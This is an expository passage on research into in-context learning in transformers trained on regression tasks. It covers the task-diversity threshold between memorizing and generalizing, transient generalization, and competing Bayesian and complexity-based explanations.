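The optimality theorem implies that the memorizing predictor has the lowest expected loss when the training tasks come from a finite list. With enough training, a large enough network should therefore match that predictor and do poorly on tasks that are not on the list. Raventós and colleagues tested this on linear regression. Their transformers behaved as predicted when the list was short, but with a long list they behaved like ridge regression and could solve new tasks. The researchers called this behaviour "non-Bayesian", which started a dispute about what the word means.

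### The task-diversity threshold

Before training, the researchers drew a list of $M$ tasks, each a vector $w$ from a standard Gaussian in eight dimensions, with $M$ a power of two up to $2^{20}$. Each training sequence used a random task from the list and contained up to 16 examples with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25, so only the tasks repeated during training. The main model was a GPT-2-style transformer with 8 layers, two attention heads per layer and vectors of length 128. It trained for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences. This gives an average of two million sequences per task for a list of 64 tasks and about 3,900 for a list of 32,768.

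Task diversity here means $M$, the number of vectors on the list. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the term to mean training on several distributions of vectors at once.

After training, the researchers tested each model on new sequences from the listed tasks and on new tasks drawn from the Gaussian. They also measured the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and those of each Bayesian predictor.

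| Tasks on the list | Behaviour of the trained model | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $2^6$ (64) | Close to the memorizing predictor, poor on new tasks | Closer to the memorizing predictor |
| Between $2^6$ and $2^{14}$ (16,384) | In between, and better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks | Closer to the memorizing predictor |
| $2^{15}$ (32,768) and more | Close to ridge regression on listed and new tasks | Closer to ridge regression |

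The last column comes from doubling and quadrupling the number of sequences per step. Raventós and colleagues define the threshold as the list length above which more data moves the model closer to ridge regression instead of further away. It lies between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Doubling the number of steps instead gave the same threshold, and models that saw the same number of sequences per task behaved alike regardless of batch size.

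At any fixed amount of data, the change from one predictor to the other is gradual. More data pushes the models on either side of the threshold in opposite directions, so the change becomes steeper. The researchers conclude that it would become a sharp phase transition with unlimited data per task. This is an extrapolation, because they trained the main model on at most four times the original amount of data.

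### Why the result was surprising

The memorizing predictor still has a clear advantage on the training data at the threshold. After fifteen examples, only about one in three million vectors from the Gaussian remains plausible, by the earlier estimate for importance sampling, so the true vector will usually be the only plausible one on a list of 32,768. A network that had memorized the list could predict with almost no error beyond the noise. Ridge regression still has an expected squared error of about 0.3, on top of the noise variance of 0.25.

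The transformer does not have this advantage. It does well on new tasks because it fails to minimize its training objective, which does not reward success on new tasks. Above the threshold, more sequences per task also bring its predictions closer to ridge regression, although one would expect them to help it learn the list.

When the number of training tasks is below the threshold, training on more sequences without adding tasks instead makes the model worse at new tasks.

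### Alternative explanations

The models may have departed from Bayes because they had not trained for long enough. To test this, Raventós and colleagues used a smaller transformer, with 4 layers and vectors of length 64, which took less compute to train for longer. Its threshold was lower, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and stayed there when they increased the data eightfold. This makes undertraining a less likely explanation, although no finite run can show what happens in the limit.

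The researchers also tested whether the model did well on new tasks only because they were close to listed ones. They took pairs of listed vectors and tested the model on tasks along the path between them, keeping the length of each vector close to that of the endpoints. Tasks in the middle of the path are typically far from anything on the list. With $2^5$ training tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing predictor along the whole path and did worse than ridge regression in the middle. With $2^{10}$, it beat the memorizing predictor in the middle, and with $2^{15}$ it did as well as ridge regression there.

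The network might also store the list imprecisely, like the predictor described earlier that replaces each listed vector with a narrow Gaussian. Raventós and colleagues chose the Gaussian width that minimized this predictor's error on new tasks. With $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, the transformer still did better on new tasks, so a uniformly blurred copy of the list does not explain its performance.

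The effect also appeared when the components of the listed vectors came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The threshold again lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$. The benchmark here was a transformer trained on a new Laplace vector in every sequence. Models above the threshold approached its performance, which suggests that they learn the distribution behind the list and do not use ridge regression by default.

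### Dimension, regularization and model size

The threshold rises slowly with the dimension of the tasks. Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment in 16 and 32 dimensions, with prompts twice as long as the dimension and the same signal-to-noise ratio. They used a larger transformer, with 12 layers and vectors of length 256.

| Dimension | Approximate threshold | Tasks per dimension |
|---|---|---|
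| 8 | $2^{14}$ | 2,048 |
| 16 | $2^{15}$ | 2,048 |
| 32 | $2^{16}$ | 2,048 |

The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible vectors grows exponentially with dimension, so a threshold that only doubles when the dimension doubles is far too low to cover it. With $2^{20}$ training tasks, the transformer's distance from ridge regression was nearly the same in all dimensions tested, while the memorizing predictor's distance varied with dimension.

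Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, lowers the threshold. Raventós and colleagues increased its strength over three orders of magnitude, and the threshold fell each time. With stronger weight decay, the models above the threshold also matched ridge regression less closely. Since explicit regularization favours the generalizing predictor, the researchers suggest that training without weight decay contains some implicit regularization with the same effect.

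The evidence on model size is mixed. Longer vectors or more layers raised the small transformer's threshold, as expected if memorizing a list takes capacity. In the main model, longer vectors had no visible effect.

The number of weights in a GPT-2-style layer is about 12 times the square of the vector length, so the main model has about 1.6 million weights and the small one about 200,000. Dividing these by the thresholds of roughly $2^{14.5}$ and $2^{11.5}$ tasks gives about 68 weights per task for each model. The match suggests a storage limit, and 68 is close to the 52 weights per task of the list-based design described earlier. But if storage were the only limit, the threshold would also have risen when the main model's vectors were made longer, and it did not.

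Limited storage does seem to matter for the Markov-chain models of Gibson and colleagues. With more than about $2^8$ chains on the list, a model memorized only some of them. If the trend continued in a straight line, a model would memorize none with more than about 5,000 chains on the list. They hypothesize that above some critical number of chains, the model settles on the generalizing solution permanently.

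### A model that can be solved exactly

Lu and colleagues set out to explain the transition mathematically, using a single layer of linear attention. Apart from one extra term, its forecast is

$$\hat y=x^\top\Gamma\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n y_jx_j\Big),$$

where training chooses the $d\times d$ matrix $\Gamma$. The forecast is linear in the entries of $\Gamma$, so fitting them to $N$ training sequences is itself a linear regression with a closed formula.

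The theory lets the dimension $d$ go to infinity while the ratios $n/d$, $M/d$ and $N/d^2$ stay fixed. Each denominator gives the order of the amount of data required. Determining $w$ takes on the order of $d$ examples in the prompt, and estimating how the components of $w$ vary together takes on the order of $d$ vectors in the list. Determining the $d^2$ entries of the matrix $\Gamma$ takes on the order of $d^2$ training sequences. In this limit, random matrix theory gives formulas for the error on listed and on new tasks. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the results.

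Lu and colleagues measure memorization by the error on new tasks minus the error on listed tasks. This gap is zero for ridge regression. When $n/d$ and $N/d^2$ both become large in a fixed proportion, the gap for linear attention tends to

$$\begin{cases}\big(1-\frac Md\big)\Big(1+\frac{c\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\Big)& M<d,\\[4pt] 0& M>d,\end{cases}\qquad c=\frac{N}{nd},$$

with outputs scaled so that their variance without noise is 1. The model therefore has a phase transition when the number of tasks equals the dimension.

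This happens because $M < d$ training vectors span only $M$ of the $d$ directions, so training contains no information about the rest. On average, a new random vector has a fraction $1-M/d$ of its squared length in those missing directions. This fraction equals the gap when the noise is small. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory to tasks that vary in only some directions, where the transition comes when the number of tasks equals the number of those directions.

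Above the transition, more training data helps on new tasks, as in the experiments. For $M>d$, $N>d^2$ and very long prompts, the error on a new task beyond the noise is

$$\sigma^2\cdot\frac{M}{M-d}\cdot\frac{1}{N/d^2-1},$$

so doubling a large number of training sequences roughly halves it. With shorter prompts, the gap between new and listed tasks shrinks in proportion to $d/M$ once the list is long. The corresponding gap for the memorizing predictor shrinks much more slowly in high dimensions, as we saw earlier.

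The theory therefore explains why the number of tasks needed can grow in proportion to the dimension, but not the size of the threshold. In eight dimensions, it predicts the transition at 8 tasks, while the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained still followed the memorizing predictor at 64 tasks and reached their threshold only after 16,384.

Much of this difference comes from what linear attention can represent. Without the extra term, the expected training loss depends on the list only through the average of the matrices $w_iw_i^\top$. For 16,384 Gaussian vectors, each entry of that average typically differs by about 0.01 from its value under the full Gaussian. Training on the list is then almost the same as training on the Gaussian, and no setting of $\Gamma$ computes the memorizing predictor. Linear attention generalizes because it cannot store a long list, but a deep transformer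 can store at least a short one, so its behaviour on long lists needs another explanation.

Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with two blocks of softmax attention and feed-forward layers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap again fell towards zero when $M$ was near $d$, and even when $M$ was somewhat smaller than $d$. These models made repeated passes over a fixed set of $10d^2$ sequences, which is 64,000 in 80 dimensions. The main experiment of Raventós and colleagues used 128 million new sequences. With so little data, a network may be unable to learn the list even if it has the capacity to store it.

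Other simple models also generalize better when they train on more tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks in ten dimensions rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two learners on functions that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs. Training on more tasks improves both learners on new tasks, but the learner with a fixed kernel becomes less accurate on the training tasks.

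These models show that a network can generalize from a finite list of tasks without a special mechanism. It is harder to explain why a transformer that can memorize 64 tasks does not memorize 32,768, even though doing so would reduce its loss.

### Whether the departure is permanent

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that above the threshold, more training only brings the model closer to ridge regression. They trained transformers on regression in eight dimensions, with 32 examples per prompt, and measured the models' distances to ridge regression and to the memorizing predictor. With lists of 256 and 512 tasks, the models still generalized after 100,000 steps. They were still getting closer to ridge regression, but they were approaching the memorizing predictor faster.

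Both distances can fall at once because the model matches neither predictor well early in training. For example, if the two predictors are 1 unit apart, the model might at first be 0.7 from ridge regression and 0.8 from the memorizing predictor. If these distances fall to 0.6 and 0.5, the model has moved closer to both, but it is now closer to the memorizing predictor than to ridge regression. A researcher who tracks only the distance to ridge regression would miss this change.

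Wurgaft and colleagues call this a refutation. It undermines the inference that a falling distance to ridge regression means the model is turning away from the list, but it doesn't contradict the measurements of Raventós and colleagues, because the distance fell in both studies. Wurgaft and colleagues also used much shorter lists and a noise variance of only about 0.03, one eighth of the original, which makes listed tasks easier to tell apart. They expect every model to move away from ridge regression eventually, though perhaps only after very long training, but they did not observe this for their longer lists.

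A theoretical result suggests the same. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) solves a simplified model of documents with hidden topics, in which the general solution appears first, lasts longer when there are more tasks, and is then replaced by the specialized one. If transformers behave similarly, the threshold is the list length beyond which memorization takes longer than the experiment, but if Gibson and colleagues are right about a critical number of tasks, the change at the threshold is permanent. Existing experiments are not enough to tell which explanation is correct for long lists.

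### What "non-Bayesian" means

Raventós and colleagues call the transformer "non-Bayesian" only "with respect to the pretraining task distribution", and they describe ridge regression as the Bayesian estimator for a Gaussian prior. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the generalizing predictor is exactly Bayesian for the wider distribution, so the right question is "under what assumptions" in-context learning is Bayesian.

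So far, the two groups disagree only about words. Both accept that the model's predictions resemble those of ridge regression when the list is long, and that ridge regression gives the posterior mean under the Gaussian but not under the list.

Even if we call ridge regression Bayesian, the original prediction was still wrong. Someone who knew the list and the optimality theorem, and assumed that training had come close to the optimum, would have expected the model trained on 32,768 tasks to fail on new ones, but it didn't. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that training reaches the optimum.

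There is also the problem of who chooses the prior, and when. Take a single prompt in one dimension, with $x=1$, $y=1$ and noise variance 0.25. A Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$ gives the estimate

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+0.25},$$

which can be any number between 0 and 1. If a model's estimate for this prompt is 0.8, we can always call it Bayesian by setting $\tau^2=1$, and we have learned nothing about the model.

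Further prompts can test the description. With $\tau^2=1$, the estimate must be 0.889 when the prompt contains the example twice and 0.923 when it appears three times. A model that gives other answers does not fit this prior. The match with ridge regression is therefore informative, because one prior accounts for predictions across many prompts of different lengths. Raventós and colleagues had also drawn the list from the Gaussian, so they did not choose it to fit the results.

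This match doesn't explain why the prior changes with the length of the list. The model behaves as if its prior were the list when there are 64 tasks and the Gaussian when there are 32,768. If we choose the prior for each list length after seeing the predictions, the Bayesian account is compatible with a threshold at 100 tasks, a threshold at a million, or no threshold. It explains the threshold only if we can predict the prior from something other than the model's behaviour.

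A statistician who saw the 32,768 training vectors could infer the Gaussian they came from, but would also notice that the same vectors keep recurring and would give them extra weight. Something must prevent the network from giving them that extra weight. Possible causes are limited storage, implicit regularization and the difficulty of finding the memorizing solution by gradient descent.

Wurgaft and colleagues' explanation is that training favours simple predictors until the evidence for a complex one outweighs its complexity. They fit three numbers to some combinations of list length and training time, then use them to predict the model's behaviour at others. Their conclusion that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian depends on assuming that the model prefers simplicity and uses training data inefficiently. This claim is stronger than the observation that ridge regression has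 a Gaussian prior, because it could fail at list lengths and training times they did not use for the fit.

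## The view that the training process selects the predictor

A transformer trained on a list of tasks can behave like the generalizing predictor for a while and later like the memorizing one, which researchers call transient generalization. The predictor a model uses therefore depends on the length of training as well as the list. Several groups explain this by a changing balance between loss and complexity. The generalizing predictor is usually simpler, but the memorizing predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks, and the lower loss counts for more as training continues.

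### Generalization that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed the change in a transformer trained to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed eight labeled images and then an unlabeled ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. But every character also kept its label throughout training, so the network could instead learn the labels of all 1,600 characters and ignore the prompt. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers tested the network on prompts with two characters and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so a network that ignored the prompt could only guess.

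Accuracy on these test prompts rose, peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. Earlier runs with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before the peak. The decline is surprising because copying from the prompt already gives the right label for every training example.

Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline, but training on more characters slowed it. Of two data sets with 256,000 images each, the one with 12,800 characters gave a higher peak and a slower decline than the one with 1,600. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline altogether, which fits the earlier finding that weight decay lowers the task-diversity threshold in regression.

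Panwar and colleagues found the same pattern in the regression experiment of Raventós and colleagues. With 128 to 2,048 tasks on the list, the error on new tasks fell to that of ridge regression, then rose, and by the end of training lay between the errors of the two Bayesian predictors. So at least some of the intermediate behaviour in the threshold experiment comes from models that were still changing when training stopped. With 4,096 tasks or more, the final models still matched ridge regression.

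The training loss does not indicate the change. In the *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, for example, it falls steadily whether the error on new tasks is rising or falling.

### The paths of 24 models

To follow the change in detail, Carroll and colleagues trained 24 copies of a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights, all starting from the same initial values. They trained 23 copies on lists of 1 to $2^{15}$ tasks and gave the other a new task in every sequence. Each list contained all the shorter ones, so the same first task was on every list.

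About 2,200 times during each run, the researchers recorded the model's predictions on 512 prompts from this shared task. Each prompt has 16 predictions, so a model at one moment is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and a training run is a path through that space. The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to all 24 paths together. The first direction mostly tracked progress in training. The second separated ridge regression from the memorizing predictors, although the analysis had included neither.

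Models with very short lists moved straight towards the memorizing predictor. With longer lists, the path bent further towards ridge regression before turning away. With 362 or more tasks, it went to ridge regression and stayed there. The two directions capture only 27.5% of the variation, and this kind of analysis can produce similar bends from random paths, but the bends are credible here because they coincide with the lowest error on new tasks.

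| Tasks on the list | Training step with the lowest error on new tasks | Closest predictor after 150,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | Generalizing |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Generalizing |

The final models changed from memorizing to generalizing at a few hundred tasks, compared with more than 16,000 in the main experiment of Raventós and colleagues. These models had more weights and trained on slightly more sequences, but they had two layers instead of eight, and the noise variance in their data was half as large. The total number of weights therefore does not determine the threshold, which depends on the details of the network and the data.

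### Measuring complexity inside a network

To explain these paths, Carroll and colleagues use singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian inference over the weights of models such as neural networks. Suppose an ideal learner starts with a prior over all possible weights and updates it on $n$ training examples. For large $n$, the posterior probability of a small region around a good setting of the weights satisfies

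$$-\log P(\text{region})\approx n\,\ell+\lambda\log n+\text{const},$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss at that setting and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient. The constant is the same for all regions, apart from smaller terms that the argument ignores. A region is more probable when the loss is low and when $\lambda$ is low.

The coefficient $\lambda$ measures how precisely the weights must be set. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. If the loss is $w^2$ for a single weight $w$, these weights form an interval with a width proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the minimum is flatter and $\lambda=1/4$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. The coefficient is therefore like half the number of weights, except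 that weights with little effect on the loss count for less.

To estimate it, the researchers sample weights near those of the trained network, favouring weights with a low loss. They then measure how much the average loss of these samples exceeds the loss at the trained weights. A large increase means the solution needs precise weights.

Suppose the memorizing solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a coefficient that is higher by 20. After 10,000 examples, its advantage from lower loss is $0.01\times10{,}000=100$ and its penalty for extra complexity is $20\ln 10{,}000\approx184$, so the generalizing solution is more probable. After 50,000 examples, the advantage is 500 and the penalty is 216, so the memorizing solution is more probable. The two are equally probable at about 19,800 examples.

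The course of training should therefore depend on the length of the list. With a short list, the memorizing solution has lower loss and lower complexity than the generalizing solution, so training should go straight to it. With a longer list, the memorizing solution has lower loss but higher complexity, so training should reach the generalizing solution first. With a very long list, the two solutions differ little in loss but a lot in complexity, so training should stay at the generalizing solution much longer.

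The measurements partly support this explanation. The difference in loss shrinks as the list grows. The estimated coefficient of the memorizing models rises with the length of the list and passes that of the generalizing models around the point where transient generalization begins. But it stops rising above 32 tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these models may only approximate the memorizing predictor. The method also cannot measure the complexity of the memorizing solution for long lists, because no model reached that solution, so the explanation is untested at the list lengths where the threshold occurs.

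### A formula for the weight of each predictor

Wurgaft and colleagues go further and predict the transformer's outputs. They assume that after the first phase of training, the model's forecast for a prompt $s$ is a weighted average of the forecasts of the two predictors:

$$h(s)=p\,f_{\text{mem}}(s)+(1-p)\,f_{\text{gen}}(s),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}} .$$

Here $p$ is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor given the training data, and $\eta$ is the log of its posterior odds against the generalizing predictor. By Bayes's rule, $\eta$ is the log of the prior odds plus the difference between the log-likelihoods that the two predictors give to the training data.

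The log-likelihood of a data set is minus its size times the average loss. If the network learned from every sequence as efficiently as an ideal Bayesian learner, the evidence for the memorizing predictor would grow in proportion to the number of training steps $N$. But the loss of real networks usually falls as a power law, $L(N)\approx L(\infty)+A/N^{\alpha}$, so later steps reduce it less. The researchers define the effective amount of data as the sum of the remaining reducible loss $A/n^{\alpha}$ over all steps $n$ up to $N$, which is proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence.

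For the prior, they assume that a network is less likely to adopt a predictor that takes more bits to describe. A predictor with a description of $K$ bits gets a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$. Together, these assumptions give

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K^{\beta},\qquad \Delta K^{\beta}=\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of its value |
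|---|---|---|
| $N$ | Number of training steps | Known |
| $\Delta L$ | Average loss of the generalizing predictor on the training tasks minus that of the memorizing predictor | Calculated from the exact predictors |
| $K_{\text{mem}},K_{\text{gen}}$ | Description length of each predictor in bits | Compressed code and tables |
| $\alpha$ | How quickly the gains from further training shrink | Fitted |
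| $\beta$ | How strongly description length counts | Fitted |
| $\gamma$ | How much evidence the effective data provide | Fitted |

The description lengths are the compressed file sizes mentioned earlier. They are only upper bounds, because no program can compute the length of the shortest possible description. Random numbers hardly compress, so $K_{\text{mem}}$ grows almost in proportion to the length of the list.

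An example with invented numbers shows how the sign of $\eta$ changes. Take a list of 128 tasks in eight dimensions. At 32 bits per number, it takes up 32,768 bits, and we can ignore the code. Suppose ridge regression takes 1,024 bits. With $\beta=0.2$, the two lengths become $32{,}768^{0.2}=8$ and $1{,}024^{0.2}=4$, so the complexity term is $4\ln 2\approx2.77$. If $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\Delta L=0.1$, then

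$$\eta=0.01\sqrt N-2.77 .$$

| Training steps | Evidence term | $\eta$ | Weight of the memorizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | −2.46 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | −1.77 | 0.15 |
| 77,000 | 2.77 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 160,000 | 4.00 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.00 | 7.23 | 1.00 |

The switch comes when $\eta=0$, which gives

$$N^*=\Big(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

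A longer list delays the switch by raising the complexity term and reducing the difference in loss. With 4,096 tasks, the list is 32 times as long, at $2^{20}$ bits, and the complexity term triples to 8.32. If $\Delta L$ also falls by half, the switch comes after about 2.8 million steps, 36 times as many as before.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, urns of coloured balls and a classification task like that of Singh and colleagues. For each combination of network width, prompt length and dimension, they trained 11 models, each on a list of 4 to 4,096 tasks. They fitted the three free parameters to 80% of the combinations of list length and training time and kept the rest for testing.

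In regression, the formula reproduced the transformers' predictions with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The calculated weight $p$ also had a correlation of 0.99 with the relative distance, which measures how much closer a model is to one predictor than to the other. The researchers had not fitted the formula to this quantity. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without $\alpha$, for example, the formula predicted memorization much too early. Models with wider feed-forward networks memorized more and had a lower fitted $\beta$, as one would expect if larger networks have a weaker bias against complexity.

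The high $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts came from listed tasks. With eight dimensions, 32 examples and the low noise of these experiments, ridge regression's squared error falls to about 0.1% of the output variance by the end of the prompt. The memorizing predictor is at least as accurate, so any mixture of the two gives nearly the same forecast late in the prompt. The correlation with the relative distance is better evidence, because that measure depends on where the two predictors differ.

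The researchers also used the formula to predict when the switch would come. In the urn experiments, the time to the switch grew faster than linearly with the number of urns, as predicted. To see the switch with longer lists, they trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. In both runs, the switch came later than the formula predicted.

Models also deviated from the formula in ways that depended on the learning rate, which the formula doesn't include. With a constant rate, they often stopped moving towards the memorizing predictor before they reached it. Lowering the rate during training corrected this only under some conditions. In one regression setting, it worked after an initial 500-step increase in the rate but failed after a 5,000-step increase.

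### Two levels of Bayesian inference

In this account, Bayes's rule describes both how each predictor updates the probabilities of tasks within a prompt and how the probabilities of the predictors change over the course of training. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore call their model hierarchical. A network that does not use its list of training tasks can still follow Bayes's rule, provided that its prior favours simple predictors strongly enough.

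On this view, if the model keeps generalizing after the evidence for the list has become overwhelming, its forecast for each prompt still follows Bayes's rule under the Gaussian prior. The departure from Bayes is in the training, which fails to update on that evidence. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe the threshold as a possible case of "non-Bayesian pre-training".

Describing training as a Bayesian update is only an analogy, because gradient descent does not compute a posterior over predictors. The analogy is useful only if it predicts the results of training better than simpler descriptions do.

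### Whether every model eventually memorizes

Both versions of the tradeoff imply that a model will eventually memorize any finite list, if the network can represent the memorizing predictor well enough to lower its loss. Raventós and colleagues found no sign of this above their threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues did see a slow drift towards memorizing, but with much shorter lists.

Wurgaft and colleagues also concede that, under their formula, generalization can last indefinitely in practice. As the list grows and the two predictors become more alike, $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the time until the switch approaches infinity, though the formula gives a finite time for any particular list.

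Carroll and colleagues considered several reasons why their models with long lists kept predicting like ridge regression throughout training, but did not settle on one. The network may lack the capacity to memorize the list, and their smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds. But the list-based design described earlier needs about 52 weights per task, or 19,000 for 362 tasks, which is less than 1% of the weights in their main network. The network should therefore have room to store the list, although two layers may be too few to use it accurately.

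Another possibility is that training was too short. With 362 to 724 tasks, the error on new tasks was lowest between steps 28,000 and 40,000, long before the end of training. The later rise in error might be the start of a slow drift away from ridge regression, but the models were still close to it when training ended. The network may also lose its ability to change. In a similar transformer, many weights in some parts of the network shrank to zero late in training, which could make further learning harder.

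The limit that Gibson and colleagues propose for Markov chains also rests on timing. They measured the time from when a model began to generalize until its training loss fell below that of the generalizing predictor, which can happen only if the model has information about the particular chains on the list. This time grew roughly as $1/(K^*-K)^2$, where $K$ is the number of chains and $K^*$, the proposed limit, is about 7,000. By this formula, a list at 90% of the limit takes 25 times as long as one at half the limit. The limit is an extrapolation, since models trained on more chains might still memorize them after longer training.

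Settling the question for regression would require repeating the original experiment with lists of about $2^{12}$ to $2^{16}$ tasks, for many times the original 500,000 training steps. The runs should include constant and falling learning rates, since the rate can affect the switch. If a model trained on $2^{15}$ tasks reached a lower loss than ridge regression on listed tasks, and its predictions on new tasks moved away from those of ridge regression, generalization above the threshold would be temporary.

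If the switch didn't happen during the run, it might still come later, so the run would not prove that generalization is permanent. If the switch times for shorter lists followed the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, longer lists would probably just need more training. If those times instead rose steeply towards infinity near a particular length, there would be a real limit. Repeating the runs with a wider network would show whether that limit depends on capacity.

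### A path with no second candidate

The formula assumes that a model always mixes two predictors that the researchers chose in advance. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) explains transient generalization without a separate generalizing predictor. The explanation uses kernel regression, which predicts by measuring how similar a new prompt is to the training prompts. The similarity measure is fixed, so the method cannot develop new internal features or circuits.

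They break the memorizing predictor down into polynomials in the numbers that make up the prompt. Kernel regression learns polynomials of low degree first, because they require fewer training sequences. The first-degree part predicts with the average of the listed tasks. When that average is zero, the third-degree part is proportional to

$$\sum_j y_j\,(x_j\cdot x),$$

which is the forecast of one gradient step from zero. The parts that serve only to memorize have higher degrees and depend on finer statistics of the list, such as its skewness and kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. For a Gaussian, these statistics have no such effect. The generalizing predictor is therefore roughly the memorizing predictor without its higher-degree parts, and a model generalizes because it has not finished learning to memorize.

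The approximation is rough for short prompts. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the third-degree part recovers only $16/(16+8+1)=64\%$ of the true vector on average. Transformers come much closer to ridge regression than this, so the theory explains the order of learning better than the accuracy of the generalizing phase.

The theory also implies that how the training tasks are distributed can matter more than how many there are. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features on only four three-dimensional tasks, chosen to have a mean of zero and equal variance in all directions. The network's predictions on new tasks were almost perfect, and it had still not memorized the four training tasks after a billion training sequences.

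They then trained a 12-layer transformer on each of three lists of 256 eight-dimensional tasks. Each list had an average of zero and equal variance in all directions. One consisted of ordinary Gaussian draws. The other two were symmetric, one with 30% of the original excess kurtosis and the other with none. All three models first approached ridge regression. The model trained on the Gaussian draws began to memorize first, the one with reduced excess kurtosis began later, and the one with no excess kurtosis generalized until the end of the run.

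This result is a problem for the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues. The two symmetric lists have the same length, so their compressed sizes should be nearly equal, and their memorizing predictors differed only slightly in error on new tasks. Unless their training losses differed much more, the formula predicts about the same time to the switch for both lists. It could fit the result only if its measure of complexity depended on the list's higher-order statistics.

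### Prompts from new tasks

In the formula, the weight $p$ depends on the list and the training time but not on the prompt. Full Bayesian inference would also update $p$ using the examples in the prompt. In the earlier example, the list contains the slopes −1, 0.5 and 2, and the noise variance is 0.25. Suppose training has left the list and the Gaussian equally probable, and the prompt contains the example $x=1$, $y=1$ ten times. Up to a common factor, the average likelihood of these examples is 0.0022 under the list and 0.096 under the Gaussian, so the odds go from even to about 43 to 1 in favour of the Gaussian.

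The memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 0.500 for this prompt, and ridge regression estimates 0.976. Averaging the two with fixed equal weights gives 0.74, while using weights that depend on the prompt gives 0.96. A model that used prompt-dependent weights would generalize much better to new tasks, even halfway through the transition.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to prompts from listed tasks, where the two predictors usually agree after enough examples. They suggest testing other prompts next. Tests on prompts from new tasks would show whether transformers give each predictor a fixed weight or keep adjusting the weights as examples arrive.

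### Description length and speed of learning

Compressed code length is also an imperfect measure of what is simple for a transformer. Wurgaft and colleagues do not count the software library that both predictors use, so inverting a matrix adds only the few characters needed to call a function. A transformer needs several layers to approximate the same operation. In three classification settings, the measure failed to account for the models' preference for memorizing short lists. The researchers then multiplied the code length of the generalizing predictor by five, which improved the fit. They acknowledge that a measure based on the architecture would be better.

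The local learning coefficient is such a measure, but it requires a trained network that already implements the solution. It therefore cannot predict when a network will switch to a solution it has not yet reached.

How quickly a network learns each solution also matters. Gibson and colleagues found a boundary at about 94 Markov chains. With fewer chains, their models went directly to memorizing, and with more they first learned to generalize from pairs of neighbouring states. The researchers then slowed the learning of the generalizing circuit by changing the gradients for one part of the first attention layer. The boundary roughly doubled, even though the architecture and training data stayed the same, and so did each predictor's loss and description length. The formula would need different values for its free parameters to fit this result, and it doesn't provide a way to calculate them.

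Near the boundary, the outcome depends on chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models with different random seeds on 94 chains. Some soon learned to generalize, others still had not after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. At any given step, the formula gives all 64 models the same weights, so here it could at best describe their average.

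## Whether training finds what a transformer can represent

A trained transformer can have a Bayes gap because no setting of its weights computes the Bayesian predictor, because its training data don't determine the right weights, or because gradient descent doesn't reach them. The size of the gap doesn't show which of these is the cause. But for one layer of linear attention, researchers can calculate the best weights and compare them with the weights that training reaches.

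### The best single layer

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, find the weights that minimize the expected loss of such a layer when the inputs and task vectors are standard Gaussian and the outputs contain Gaussian noise. For any prompt, the layer's forecast is the dot product of the new input with some vector $\hat w_{\text{layer}}$. The best weights also minimize the Bayes gap, which here is the average of $\lVert\hat w_{\text{layer}}-\hat w_{\text{ridge}}\rVert^2$ over prompts. The gap can't be zero, because $\hat w_{\text{layer}}$ is a low-degree polynomial in the examples, while the ridge formula contains the inverse of $X^\top X+\sigma^2I$.

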